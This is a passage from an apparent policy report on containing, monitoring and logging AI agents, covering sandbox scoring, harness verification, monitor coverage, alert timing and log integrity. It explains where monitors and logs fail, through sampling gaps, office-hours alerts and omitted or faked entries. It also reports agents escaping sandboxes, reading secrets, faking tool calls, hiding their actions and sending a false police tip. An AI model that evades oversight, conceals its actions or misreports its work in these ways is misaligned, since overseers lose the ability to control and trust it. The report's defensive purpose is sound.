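| Multiply the failure rates | Any one working layer stops the agent, and failures are independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Multiply the failure rates, then add the shared credential | The same, except that the credential disables all three layers | About 1 in 200 |
| Raftari's minimum | The weakest layer determines the result | 1 in 100 |
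| Raftari's product | Every layer has to hold, and failures are independent | About 3 in 100 |

Multiplying the scores gives the chance that every layer holds, which is lower than the score of any single layer. This is appropriate if each layer guards a different route, because the agent needs only one to fail. Multiplying the failure rates is appropriate if the layers back one another up on the same route. Most real systems combine both arrangements. For example, three independent controls might guard the container's direct connection to the internet while a single filter guards the mirror. An agent that tries both routes will escape through the mirror about once in 100 runs, however well the team protects the direct connection.

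The minimum score is therefore a sensible starting point for judging containment against an agent that looks for weak points, but it can overstate containment when there are many routes. If six areas each score 0.99 and each covers a different route, the minimum is still 0.99, but the chance that all six hold is only 0.94.

Neither formula accounts for the shared credential. Raftari warns that organisations must measure such correlated failures separately, because several controls offer little extra protection if they depend on the same service or credential. A team can do this by disabling one layer or shared service at a time and attacking what remains. If disabling one service opens every route, the layers are not independent. The scores are harder to obtain. Raftari describes the model as a specification for research rather than a calibrated predictor, so for now it is better for finding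 weak layers than for predicting how often agents will escape.

### Proving that the harness enforces a limit

Unlike a test, which covers only the actions an agent tried, a proof can cover every action the agent could request. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) treats the harness as ordinary software and proves that it enforces a policy whatever the model outputs.

Their method works for properties they call boundary-enforceable. A program must be able to check such a property from the requested action, its details, the resulting external event and the state of the system, without interpreting the model's text. For example, "the agent reads files only in its workspace" qualifies, but "the agent's report is truthful" does not.

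The proof makes no assumptions about the model's training or intentions. It allows the model to request any action that the harness's interface can express, in any order. It shows that an abstract description of the harness obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests. It also shows that each step of a more detailed description matches a step of the abstract one and leaves the two in matching states. If the two descriptions also start in matching states, the detailed one can never produce an event that the policy forbids. The proof treats a refused request as an event with no external effect.

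Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The policy restricted file reads to one folder and tool calls to an allowlist, and capped the number of steps. The interface had only four types of action. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for two small example agents, and Dafny checked each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Because Dafny checks the logic, users don't have to trust the language model that wrote a proof, but someone still has to check that the policy matches what the organisation intended.

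In one of the experiments, the researchers gave the language model a policy template that had no field for what one of the example agents did. When the model could see the agent's code, it left the closest field empty. That part of the policy then applied to an empty record, which made it true but useless, yet it passed all the quality checks. Similarly, a proof for the coding agent might show that every recorded connection went to an approved server even though the harness never recorded any connections.

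The guarantee also depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect the agent can have passes through the verified interface. The coding agent's tools for reading, creating and editing files suit the method well, but the agent does not meet this condition because its fourth tool runs shell commands, and a single command can do almost anything the container permits. For a shell command, the proof would show only that the agent had used an approved tool. Replacing the shell with a narrow "run the tests" action would not solve the problem, because the tests would run code that the agent had written.

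The package mirror poses a similar problem. A proof could show that the harness contacts only the mirror, but not what the mirror does with a request. The proof also depends on the software and hardware beneath the harness. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that could give a program extra privileges and that went undiscovered for nearly a decade. They therefore recommend running a verified harness inside a sandbox, even though they classify the evidence for sandboxes as only empirical.

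Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. That is true of requests made through the interface, but a more capable agent is also more likely to find a way around it. Like the shared credential, an unnoticed way around the interface limits how reliable the whole system can be. If one installation in 200 has such a gap, the overall failure rate is at least the rate at which agents find and use it, even with a perfect proof.

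Formal verification suits an agent with a few fixed actions better than one that needs a shell. An invoice agent that can only read a record, propose a correction and request approval would be a good candidate. Verification could show that it has no way to change a supplier's bank details without approval, which no number of clean trials could establish. Moon and Varshney have not yet shown that the method works for large commercial frameworks with dozens of actions.

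### Disconnection and sandbox grades as evidence

Physical disconnection is much easier to verify than a filter. An inspector can check in minutes that a machine has no network cable or wireless adapter, and the result does not depend on the model's capability. The remaining failures are mostly human mistakes, such as a cable in the wrong socket. These are closer to independent across set-ups, so the 3/*n* rule is more reliable here. If inspectors check 300 set-ups and find no stray connection, the error rate is probably below 1%. They still need to check each new set-up, because an agent may well find a stray connection. Disconnection is easy to check, which is a good argument for the researchers' proposal to make it the default.

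An inspector has to check every service inside the enclosure as well as the agent's own machine, because a statement that the environment is disconnected is not evidence by itself.

A common scale would make it easier to compare the many partial arrangements between full disconnection and an open network. One attempt is the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026 and still under review by its users. It gives a strength score from 0 to 4 to each of seven layers of a sandbox: separation of the agent from the host machine, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and records. The score descriptions below come from TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder. The network examples are illustrative.

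| Score | Meaning | Example for the network layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | The agent can contact any address |
| 1 | The limit works only if the agent's software cooperates | A setting asks programs to use a proxy, but they can ignore it |
| 2 | Software outside the agent's process enforces the limit, but an operator could change it | A gateway permits only listed destinations |
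| 3 | The operating system's core enforces the limit, and nobody can reverse it once it applies | The system permanently blocks the process from opening connections |
| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

Separate scores help because a sandbox can be strong in one layer and weak in another. A post on the blog georgebuilds, which presents the taxonomy, says the most common set-up combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials, and calls this "a false sense of security". The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. As with Raftari's minimum, a high score in one layer cannot compensate for a low score in another. An organisation that combines several products takes the highest score among them for each layer.

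A TechRadar article could only partly score OpenAI's test environment from public disclosures. OpenAI had called the environment "highly isolated" without naming the mechanism, and its public account did not cover the file layer or resource limits. The network appeared to deserve a 2 and the credentials a 0 or 1. The low credential score would have been a useful warning, but the network score shows a weakness in the scale, because a 2 meets the taxonomy's threshold for preventing data theft and agents still got through that network boundary. If the files and credentials had also scored 2, data theft would have counted as addressed under the taxonomy.

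The scale grades the type of mechanism, not whether a particular installation works. A gateway scores 2 even if its software contains an undiscovered flaw. A mechanism in the operating system's core scores 3, but Copy Fail shows that the core can be faulty too. Taking the highest score for each layer also ignores shared weaknesses, such as one credential that controls several products. According to the article, the taxonomy also does not cover what happens after containment fails or how quickly an alert reaches a person.

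The taxonomy's creators have scored 26 products, but TechRadar reports that they inferred nearly all the scores from documentation. Scores inferred this way can only suggest which mechanisms to test. The creators also supply a probe that an organisation can run inside its own sandbox to check the claims. Its results could form part of the connectivity evidence if the organisation runs it on the exact configuration the agent will use.

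## What is the least monitoring an agent needs?

Testers can miss a flaw in a boundary, so an organisation also needs a way to detect when an agent crosses it and stop the agent in time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute adds that many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits.

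A law that only required "adequate" monitoring would give an inspector nothing to measure. The duty becomes easier to check if a drafter breaks it into six outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Divide the runs that a monitor examined by all the runs that took place |
| Detection | Stage violations without warning the monitoring team, and count the share that raise an alert |
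| Time to alert | Time the gap between a staged violation and its alert |
| Time to stop | Time the gap between the alert and the agent's last action |
| Independence | Try to read, change or disable the monitor from the agent's position |
| Authority | Ask at a random hour who can halt the run without anyone else's permission, and have that person do it |

### Coverage and detection

An organisation catches a violation only if a monitor examines the run and detects the problem. If monitors examine 90% of runs and detect 99% of the violations in them, the organisation catches about 89% of all violations (0.90 × 0.99), assuming violations are equally common in examined and unexamined runs. Detecting every violation in the examined runs would add only about one percentage point, while examining every run would add about ten.

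Gaps of this size occur in practice. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). OpenAI says it has corrected most of the faults they found. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the expanded system covers internal Codex use, as well as all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from rewards) for frontier models.

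Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, and Diario TI reports that this traffic included the cybersecurity tests that went wrong. At that rate, the sample had about a 1.2% chance of including any of the six runs behind Anthropic's first three incidents. Sampling can show how often common mistakes happen, but it will nearly always miss a rare event.

An organisation also has to know how many runs it has. Participants in NIST workshops mentioned employees who use AI services through personal accounts and devices, and this use never appears in the employer's figures. TechRadar advises companies to keep an inventory of all their agents, listing each one's owner, access and model. An inspector could check the inventory against an independent measure, such as the number of credentials issued or the computing bill.

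The 3/*n* rule gives the number of staged violations needed to test detection. If an organisation detects all 300 in a test, it probably misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people have to meet it. For example, an organisation that writes its own staged violations can write easy ones, so somebody else should choose them and change them between tests.

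monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. These include the claims that monitors run wherever the developer uses its agents internally, that they would detect an agent that went rogue there, and that the monitors can themselves be trusted. Trust is a separate claim because developers often build monitors from their own models, which may share a weakness with the agents they watch.

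### When a person is too slow

Monitoring prevents harm only if the alert, the decision and the shutdown together take less time than the harm does. Suppose an agent that pays invoices can change a supplier's bank details and send a payment in four seconds. A monitor reviews its work every 30 minutes. A person opens the alert three minutes after it arrives and needs five more minutes to understand it and stop the agent.

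In the worst case, the violation begins just after a review, and the agent has 38 minutes, enough for 570 payments. Continuous review would remove the half-hour wait, but the agent could still make 120 payments in the eight minutes the person needs. Hiring faster staff would reduce that number but would not prevent the first payment. The organisation needs a block that acts before the money leaves, such as a rule that holds any payment to a changed account until somebody approves it.

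The response times in the example are realistic. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic at least every 30 minutes. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, OpenAI's system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. That is a large improvement on July, when agents read nearly three stored secrets a minute during the hours responders took to act. At that pace, agents would have read about 50 secrets in the 18 minutes before a person began reviewing the September alert.

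Some harm takes much longer to happen. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, and Business Today reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have given a person ample time to stop the agents. However, OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different incident than that they would catch a repeat of this one.

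A legal minimum should therefore depend on how fast an action can do harm and whether anyone can reverse it. If the harm can occur within the organisation's measured response time, the rule should require a block or an approval beforehand. Monitoring can be enough for slower actions. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting a policy in advance for how to respond in defined scenarios, and having the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards separately from monitoring.

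An alert is useful only if someone with authority acts on it, as OpenAI's disregarded alert in June showed. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts reach human responders only during office hours, except in frontier training, and that OpenAI has turned off alerts for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour work week covers 24% of all hours. An alert at 18:00 on a Friday could wait 63 hours until 9:00 on Monday, more than twice the warning time in the replay.

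Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill. A small company could instead have its software pause any run that raises an alert while nobody is on duty, and let the named person decide whether to restart it.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Take a million runs, of which 20 contain a real violation. The monitor detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary runs:

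Real violations flagged: 20 × 0.99 ≈ 20

Ordinary runs flagged: 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

About one alert in 51 is real. To make half the alerts real, the organisation would have to cut the false-alarm rate to a fiftieth of its original level, or about 0.002%.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how quickly the runs take place. If each alert takes half an hour to review, the 1,020 alerts take 510 hours. Spread over a year, that is about three alerts a day, which one person could handle part-time. If the million runs take place in a week, the organisation receives 146 alerts a day and needs nine or ten people reviewing them every day, including weekends. With fewer people, a queue forms and the time to stop grows, even though the monitor is as fast as before, because a real alert may wait behind dozens of false ones.

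Organisations can reduce the load by reviewing alerts in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Suspicious cases then go to an AI reviewer and an investigative agent before people see them. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the AI reviewer.

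Suppose a second stage dismisses 95% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 95% of the real ones. People then receive about 50 false alarms and 19 real ones, which is a manageable load. But the second stage dismisses one real violation, which lowers overall detection from 99% to 94%. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the probes for further review. That sample can reveal a kind of behaviour that the probes regularly miss, but it has only a 1 in 20 chance of catching any single missed violation.

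A legal minimum that specified only a detection rate would be easy to satisfy on paper, because a monitor that flags every run detects every violation. If regulators treated a large number of alerts as a sign of poor control, organisations would have a reason to make their monitors less sensitive. A better test covers everything from the violation to the shutdown, with staged violations hidden among ordinary runs. For example, a rule could say:

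"The organisation must stop at least 95% of the violations that an independent party stages, each within the time the organisation has declared for that type of action."

The time an organisation declares for stopping a violation would have to be shorter than the time the violation takes to cause harm. Stopping all of sixty staged violations within the declared time would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the organisation stops at least 95% of such violations in time. An organisation whose staff had too many false alarms to respond in time would fail, even if its monitor performed well when tested alone.

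Another option is to pause every flagged run automatically. In the example, this would interrupt about one ordinary run in 1,000, which a laboratory testing a model can easily tolerate. Interruptions become much more common if the monitor judges each action instead of each run. An agent that takes 1,000 actions per run, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each, would be interrupted needlessly at least once in 63% of its runs. Blocking actions before they happen therefore works best for a few dangerous kinds of action that software can identify exactly, such as a change of bank details.

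### What a monitor can watch

An agent leaves evidence in several places, and each kind of evidence has gaps.

| Layer | What a monitor can find there | What it can miss | Named for monitoring in the October US practices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reasoning, outputs and internal activity, sometimes before the agent acts | Plans that the model does not write down | Yes |
| Harness | Each tool call and its result | What a script does after it starts | Yes |
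| Host | Programs, files and processes on the agent's machine | Effects on other machines | Yes |
| Network | Destinations and amounts of data | The purpose of traffic to an approved service | Yes |
| Identity | Use of accounts, access grants and tokens in other systems | Actions that need no login | No |

National Law Review reports that the agencies want both programmed checks and real-time monitors across the four layers they name. TechRadar criticizes the agencies for omitting identity. That criticism matters most for companies that rent agents, because identity may be the only layer they can monitor. If a law copied the agencies' list, these companies could not do most of the monitoring it required, and they would have no duty to monitor identity.

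TechRadar recommends that customers learn how each agent's identity normally behaves and raise an alert when that behaviour changes. An invoice agent that suddenly created a new access token would trigger an alert, even though the request came from a valid account. This works only if each agent has its own credential. If ten agents and three employees share one account, the customer cannot tell whose behaviour has changed.

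The layers also differ in how easily the agent can reach them. An agent that takes over its machine may be able to interfere with a monitor on that machine, but a gateway elsewhere on the network or the accounting system's record of logins is harder to affect. According to National Law Review, the agencies also recommend treating the agent's outputs as possible attacks on the monitors that read them. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor failures and tampering. A rule could require that an agent be shut down whenever its monitoring fails or is disabled by tampering.

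### How far can anyone rely on a model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and a monitor that reads it may find a problem before the agent acts. Tool calls alone show that a model published a package, but its reasoning can show that it knew the package might harm someone, as Claude Mythos 5's reasoning did.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on this reasoning for monitoring and regard it as fragile. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, had become harder to monitor. The AI Security Institute warns more generally that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The same monitor may therefore have a lower detection rate on a new model than on its predecessor.

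Developers may be able to preserve readable reasoning, but Baker and colleagues, whose work NIST cites, predict that doing so may involve a "monitorability tax", such as releasing a slightly weaker model or spending more on computing. Competition discourages a company from accepting this disadvantage alone, which is an argument for applying an outcome-based requirement to every company.

A regulator could have testers measure how many staged violations a monitor catches, once with the agent's reasoning and once with only its actions. The regulator should not make "readable reasoning" the required result, because a developer could train a model to produce reassuring text. If the monitor catches 98% of violations with the reasoning and 60% without it, the organisation depends heavily on reasoning that may become less reliable. It could still use the reasoning, but it would have to meet the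 legal minimum for detection from the actions alone or restrict what the agent can reach. The organisation should repeat both measurements for every new model.

### Obstacles to a common minimum

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) describes the practical difficulties of monitoring, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It covers all monitoring after release, including whether a system still performs well and how it affects its users, so only part of it concerns agents that break limits.

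Participants said they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. Suitable measures vary with the use, which makes it hard to build common tools or compare organisations. Many organisations have no baseline for normal performance and no threshold for when a departure from it should trigger action. People who monitor models in use also often lack reliable answers to check outputs against. Staged violations avoid this last problem because the tester knows which runs contain a violation.

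Monitoring long agent tasks is also expensive, qualified people are scarce, and human review is hard to expand as quickly as a popular product grows. One participant observed that suppliers have no reason to build monitoring until customers want it. Evidence may be scattered across many machines and companies, and there are not yet standard identifiers for tracking an agent from one service to another. Rao and colleagues report concern that a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is monitoring it, which would make it look better behaved in staged tests than it is in real use.

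Participants in the report disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor, how often, and at what point an AI feature inside an ordinary product becomes too minor to need monitoring. They also asked how to monitor an air-gapped system. The proposal to disconnect dangerous agents makes that question pressing, because removing every network link also removes the usual way to send alerts. The organisation would need staff or an automatic shutdown inside the enclosure, or a link that carries data only outwards and that the agent cannot use.

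These obstacles mean that a single numerical standard for all agents is not yet realistic. They are less serious in tests of frontier models, where one organisation usually controls the machines and knows exactly what the agent is allowed to do.

### Seeing a problem and being able to stop it

The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, pairs monitoring with the ability to intervene by assessing a system's observability and controllability. Observability is how far people can monitor the basis for the system's decisions, its internal state and its flow of data in real time. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour.

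| | People can control it | People cannot control it |
|---|---|---|
| **People can observe it** | The ideal: they find the cause and contain it quickly | They see the problem but cannot intervene |
| **People cannot observe it** | They can stop it but do not know the cause, so they may stop too much | Nobody is managing the system |

For agents, the institute recommends recording plans, calls to outside services and changes to the agent's memory. Operators should be able to cut off each service, software module or form of memory separately, and should have a higher-privilege control channel that keeps working when the agent misbehaves. In one of the institute's hypothetical cases, a production-planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. Without good monitoring, staff notice only after the goods have left, and the three companies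 involved cannot establish the cause. With good monitoring, software blocks the shipment and lets the agent's other work continue.

The criteria show a weakness in any minimum that counts only alerts, because an organisation could detect every problem and still be unable to stop it. But the institute sets no thresholds, and its cases illustrate the idea without testing it. Its preference for stopping as little as possible suits a factory better than a test of a dangerous model. If responders do not know how far a problem extends, as with OpenAI's package server, stopping the whole run is safer, and in a test it usually disrupts little.

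The institute also envisages an AI system that infers the cause of an incident and chooses the smallest effective response. Such a system could act faster than a person, but its mistakes would need to be measured as a monitor's are, because the agent would keep running whenever the response was too small.

### The cost to privacy

A test of a frontier model usually involves no customers, so an organisation can monitor everything without intruding on anyone. A deployed agent may read its user's email, medical questions or company accounts, and a monitor that examines the agent's work will also process this information. Rao and colleagues report that even details such as timestamps and activity records can let an outsider identify the user.

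False alarms make the intrusion worse. If the million runs in the earlier example belonged to different customers, reviewers would open about 1,020 people's sessions to find 20 violations. About 98% of those people's agents would have done nothing wrong. A more sensitive monitor would find more violations, but reviewers would have to open more people's sessions to find them.

Some tools expose less of what they monitor by reporting patterns across many conversations, but this hides the details needed to catch a single agent. A law could require monitoring of every action a deployed agent takes and every destination it sends data to, which software can check without showing the contents to anyone. Reviewers would open the contents only after an alert, and read only enough to decide whether to stop the agent. This would still miss some violations, such as an agent sending confidential figures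 to an approved recipient who should not have them. An organisation whose agents handle such data would have to let software read the messages or keep the agents away from the data.

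## What must be logged, and for how long?

A monitor needs a record of an agent's activity only long enough to raise an alert, but an investigator may need it months later, when the container that ran the agent no longer exists. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) reports that several agencies lacked the logs to investigate the SolarWinds attack, in which spies reached US government networks through a tampered software update. In 2021 the White House budget office ordered agencies to keep far more logs, but it replaced that order in May 2026 because storing vast quantities of them "without clear utility" had proved unworkable for most agencies. Logging rules for AI agents therefore have to specify which records to keep as well as how long to keep them.

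### What an investigator needs

National Law Review reports that the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for time-stamped logs that let an investigator reconstruct an agent's steps, tool calls and written reasoning. The table divides these logs into separate records and suggests a writer for each, preferring writers the agent cannot easily influence.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Suggested writer |
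|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness, tools and approval rules | Which system acted, and under which settings | The service that starts the run |
| Instructions, and everything the agent read | Whether somebody asked for the action | The harness |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What the agent tried and what came back | The harness, and the service it called |
| Refused actions | Whether the agent kept pushing at a limit | The component that refused |
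| Approvals | Who allowed what, and when | A separate authorisation server |
| Credentials used | Which systems the agent could enter, and what to cancel | The systems that accepted them |
| Network records | Where data went, including by routes the harness never saw | A gateway outside the agent's machine |
| Timestamps | The order of events on different machines | Every writer, using one trusted time source |

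The record of what the agent read matters because the agencies' definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed. Suppose the agent opened a web page and then did something forbidden. If the log contains only the page's address and the page has since changed, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent followed an instruction planted by an outsider or acted on its own.

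Version records need similar precision. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for coding agents. Kainan and Hershman both work for JFrog, which makes the package-server software that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages. Their format requires the harness's name and version but makes the model's identity optional. This makes the logs less useful for investigating incidents, because two models in the same harness may behave very differently. The format has separate fields for the model a user requested and the model that actually ran, so a regulator could make the second compulsory.

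The log should also include the model's written reasoning, but only as the model's own account. Anthropic has since said that its July diagnosis relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It also found that a type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model had written that the environment was simulated, even though the tool calls showed an upload to a real public registry.

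### An email without a recipient

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through an invented case. A law firm's agent can read one folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. A minimal log entry for one of the agent's emails might read:

```
2026-03-06 15:40 UTC | doc-agent | send_email | success
```

This entry would fit an approved message to a client's lawyer just as well as a leak. A fuller entry would separate the two:

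```
2026-03-06 15:40 UTC | doc-agent | send_email | success
reference:            tx-23
recipient:            press@example.net
attachment hash:      41ab...07
confirmed in chat by: user alvarez
permission from authorisation server: none
```

The recipient shows that the document went to the press. The hash is a short value that is computed from the attachment and changes if the file changes, so an investigator can use it to identify the document without the log containing a copy. The reference number links the entry to the mail gateway's own record of the delivery.

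The last two lines show whether the email broke the firm's policy, which requires a separate server to first issue a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. Somebody using Alvarez's account confirmed something in the agent's chat window, but the server never issued a permission. If the log had contained only the word "approved", the firm's statement would have looked true.

Accurate timestamps matter too. For another email in the case, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock had been five seconds slow, the approval would have come after the delivery.

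Developers could easily produce the minimal entry while following current advice. A draft internet standard on agent identity, dated September 2026, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao points out that these fields include the action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. Guidance from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, does ask developers to log those arguments. An outcome-based rule could require each entry to let an outsider work out what the action affected and who authorised it.

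### A genuine log can still leave things out

Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them. The usual way to show this is to chain the entries together. For entry number *i*, the software computes a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

In a hash-chained log, editing one entry changes its hash and every later one. But a person who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute the later hashes. Signing each entry prevents this only if that person can't access the signing key. Checkpoints give stronger protection. The organisation regularly sends the latest hash to another party, and a rewritten chain will not match the hash that party holds. With hourly checkpoints, somebody could still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries undetected.

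A log is complete if every relevant action has an entry, and signatures cannot show that it is. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible months. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with permission. In the other, it also sends email *c* without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both months, and every signature and checkpoint is valid. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both cases, and so cannot establish from it that every email had permission.

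The auditor needs a second record that the agent does not write. If *A* is the set of emails in the agent's log and *G* is the set in the mail gateway's log, the auditor should check both differences:

- *G* − *A* contains emails that left the firm without an entry in the agent's log.
- *A* − *G* contains entries for emails that never reached the gateway. Either the entries are false or the emails left by another route.

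In Zhao's case, the gateway lists four external emails with attachments, but the agent's correctly signed log lists three. Comparing the two shows that an email is missing from the agent's log, but not who sent it, because a person may have used the agent's account. If the gateway also recorded which program had connected, that record could show whether the agent or a person sent the email.

Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026), who inserted 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test is small, but the hash chain's failure fits the argument, since a hash chain protects whatever the harness writes, true or false.

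The proof assumes that an agent may omit actions but never invents them. But Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review of the OpenAI incident found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, the agents often tried to hide what they had done. The argument about completeness still holds, because false entries only make a log harder to trust. However, they weaken another of Zhao's conclusions, that the agent's own entry can establish that it sent a forbidden email. The auditor would need independent evidence of the sender too.

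An agent's web searches are harder to log than its emails. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a network gateway may record which site the agent contacted but not what it requested. The organisation can decrypt the traffic at the gateway, which exposes more private data, or rely on the site's own logs.

### Can anyone retrieve the records?

Availability means that an investigator can obtain the records in time and use them. CISA published a logging guide for federal agencies in August 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) explains that a log can be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks important details, has unreliable timestamps or consists of summaries. CISA's guide also treats AI outputs as derived data, so an AI-written summary of a run should not replace the original record.

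Anthropic began its review on 23 July and identified its first three incidents the next day. It could do this only because it still had the transcripts.

An inspector can test availability by asking for the records of 60 runs chosen at random. If the organisation produces complete, readable records for all 60 within the required time, it can probably do so for at least 95% of its runs, by the 3/*n* rule.

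The law must also specify what happens when a record is missing. In Zhao's case, there is no record that one email was permitted, but the authorisation server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao would call it undecidable whether the email was permitted and report the lost log as a separate failing. That is fair to the firm, but an organisation would benefit from losing an incriminating log unless the loss carried its own penalty.

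### Testing what an organisation claims

Zhao argues that a claim about an agent can be audited only if it specifies four things before anyone examines the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of our policy" specifies the first two. A single email without permission would contradict that claim, provided the permission log is complete. Confirming it requires matching every such email to a permission.

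The table applies the method to four common claims that depend on logs.

| Claim | Evidence that could settle it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | Version numbers of the model, tools and controls in each run's record, compared with those in force | Whether the documentation covers the controls at all |
| "Every external action is logged." | The agent's log, with arguments, compared in both directions with a record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded route |
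| "A person approves every external transmission." | A permission from a separate server that covers the action's arguments and was valid at the time | What the person understood when approving it |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hashes compared with another party's checkpoint, plus a record the agent does not write | Whether tampering is impossible, and any events missing from both records |

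No organisation can fully support the last claim, because checks that reveal tampering don't prove that tampering is impossible. An organisation should promise at most that its logs are "tamper-evident". Zhao has not yet tested the method on real logs.

### The European log duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring of the product after sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The Act prescribes no format. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where they must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match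 and the people who verified the result.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify whether a log needs an email's recipient, a checkpoint or a second writer, so it states an outcome without a way to measure it. A sensible addition would be a test of whether a log can be altered without detection. The Help Net Security article, whose author is developing a tool for signing agent logs, argues that a log that fails this test has no value as evidence. That overstates the point, since an investigator can often confirm an unsigned entry from another system's records.

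Article 19 requires providers to keep whichever of these logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A retailer that rents a high-risk agent from a platform may control very few of the logs.

Many business agents, such as the invoice agent, are not high-risk, although the same article tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk". The duties do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

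Technical standards should eventually supply the missing detail. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, was in its approval stage on 29 September 2026, according to Zhao. If the European Commission formally recognises the finished standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, entered its final ballot on 28 August. Such ballots normally last eight weeks, so this one was due to close in late October. An international standard does not create that legal presumption by itself. In the United States, NIST may update its general log-management guidance to cover AI models and forensic evidence, but MeriTalk reports that it has set no deadline.

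### Is six months long enough?

The six-month minimum would have been too short for one of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic disclosed its January incident on 9 September, at least 221 days after it happened, and Reuters reports that the company found it only in August. An organisation that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have erased the record by 31 July, even if the run took place on the last day of January.

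The EU duty would not have applied to that run, because testing a model's hacking ability is not one of the Act's high-risk uses and the run took place almost two years before the duty begins. The comparison is only about the length of the period, not Anthropic's compliance.

TechRadar describes a shorter period, 90 days, as typical and warns that evidence may disappear before victims hear of an incident. The table compares three retention periods with the known delays, including the delay for a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

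| Event in 2026 | Delay | Log kept 90 days | Log kept six months | Log kept one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip, 18 July | 72 days to detection | Available | Available | Available |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal, 18 June | 84 days to notice | Available for six more days | Available | Available |
| Anthropic's earliest incident of the first three, April | 85–114 days to detection | Probably gone | Available | Available |
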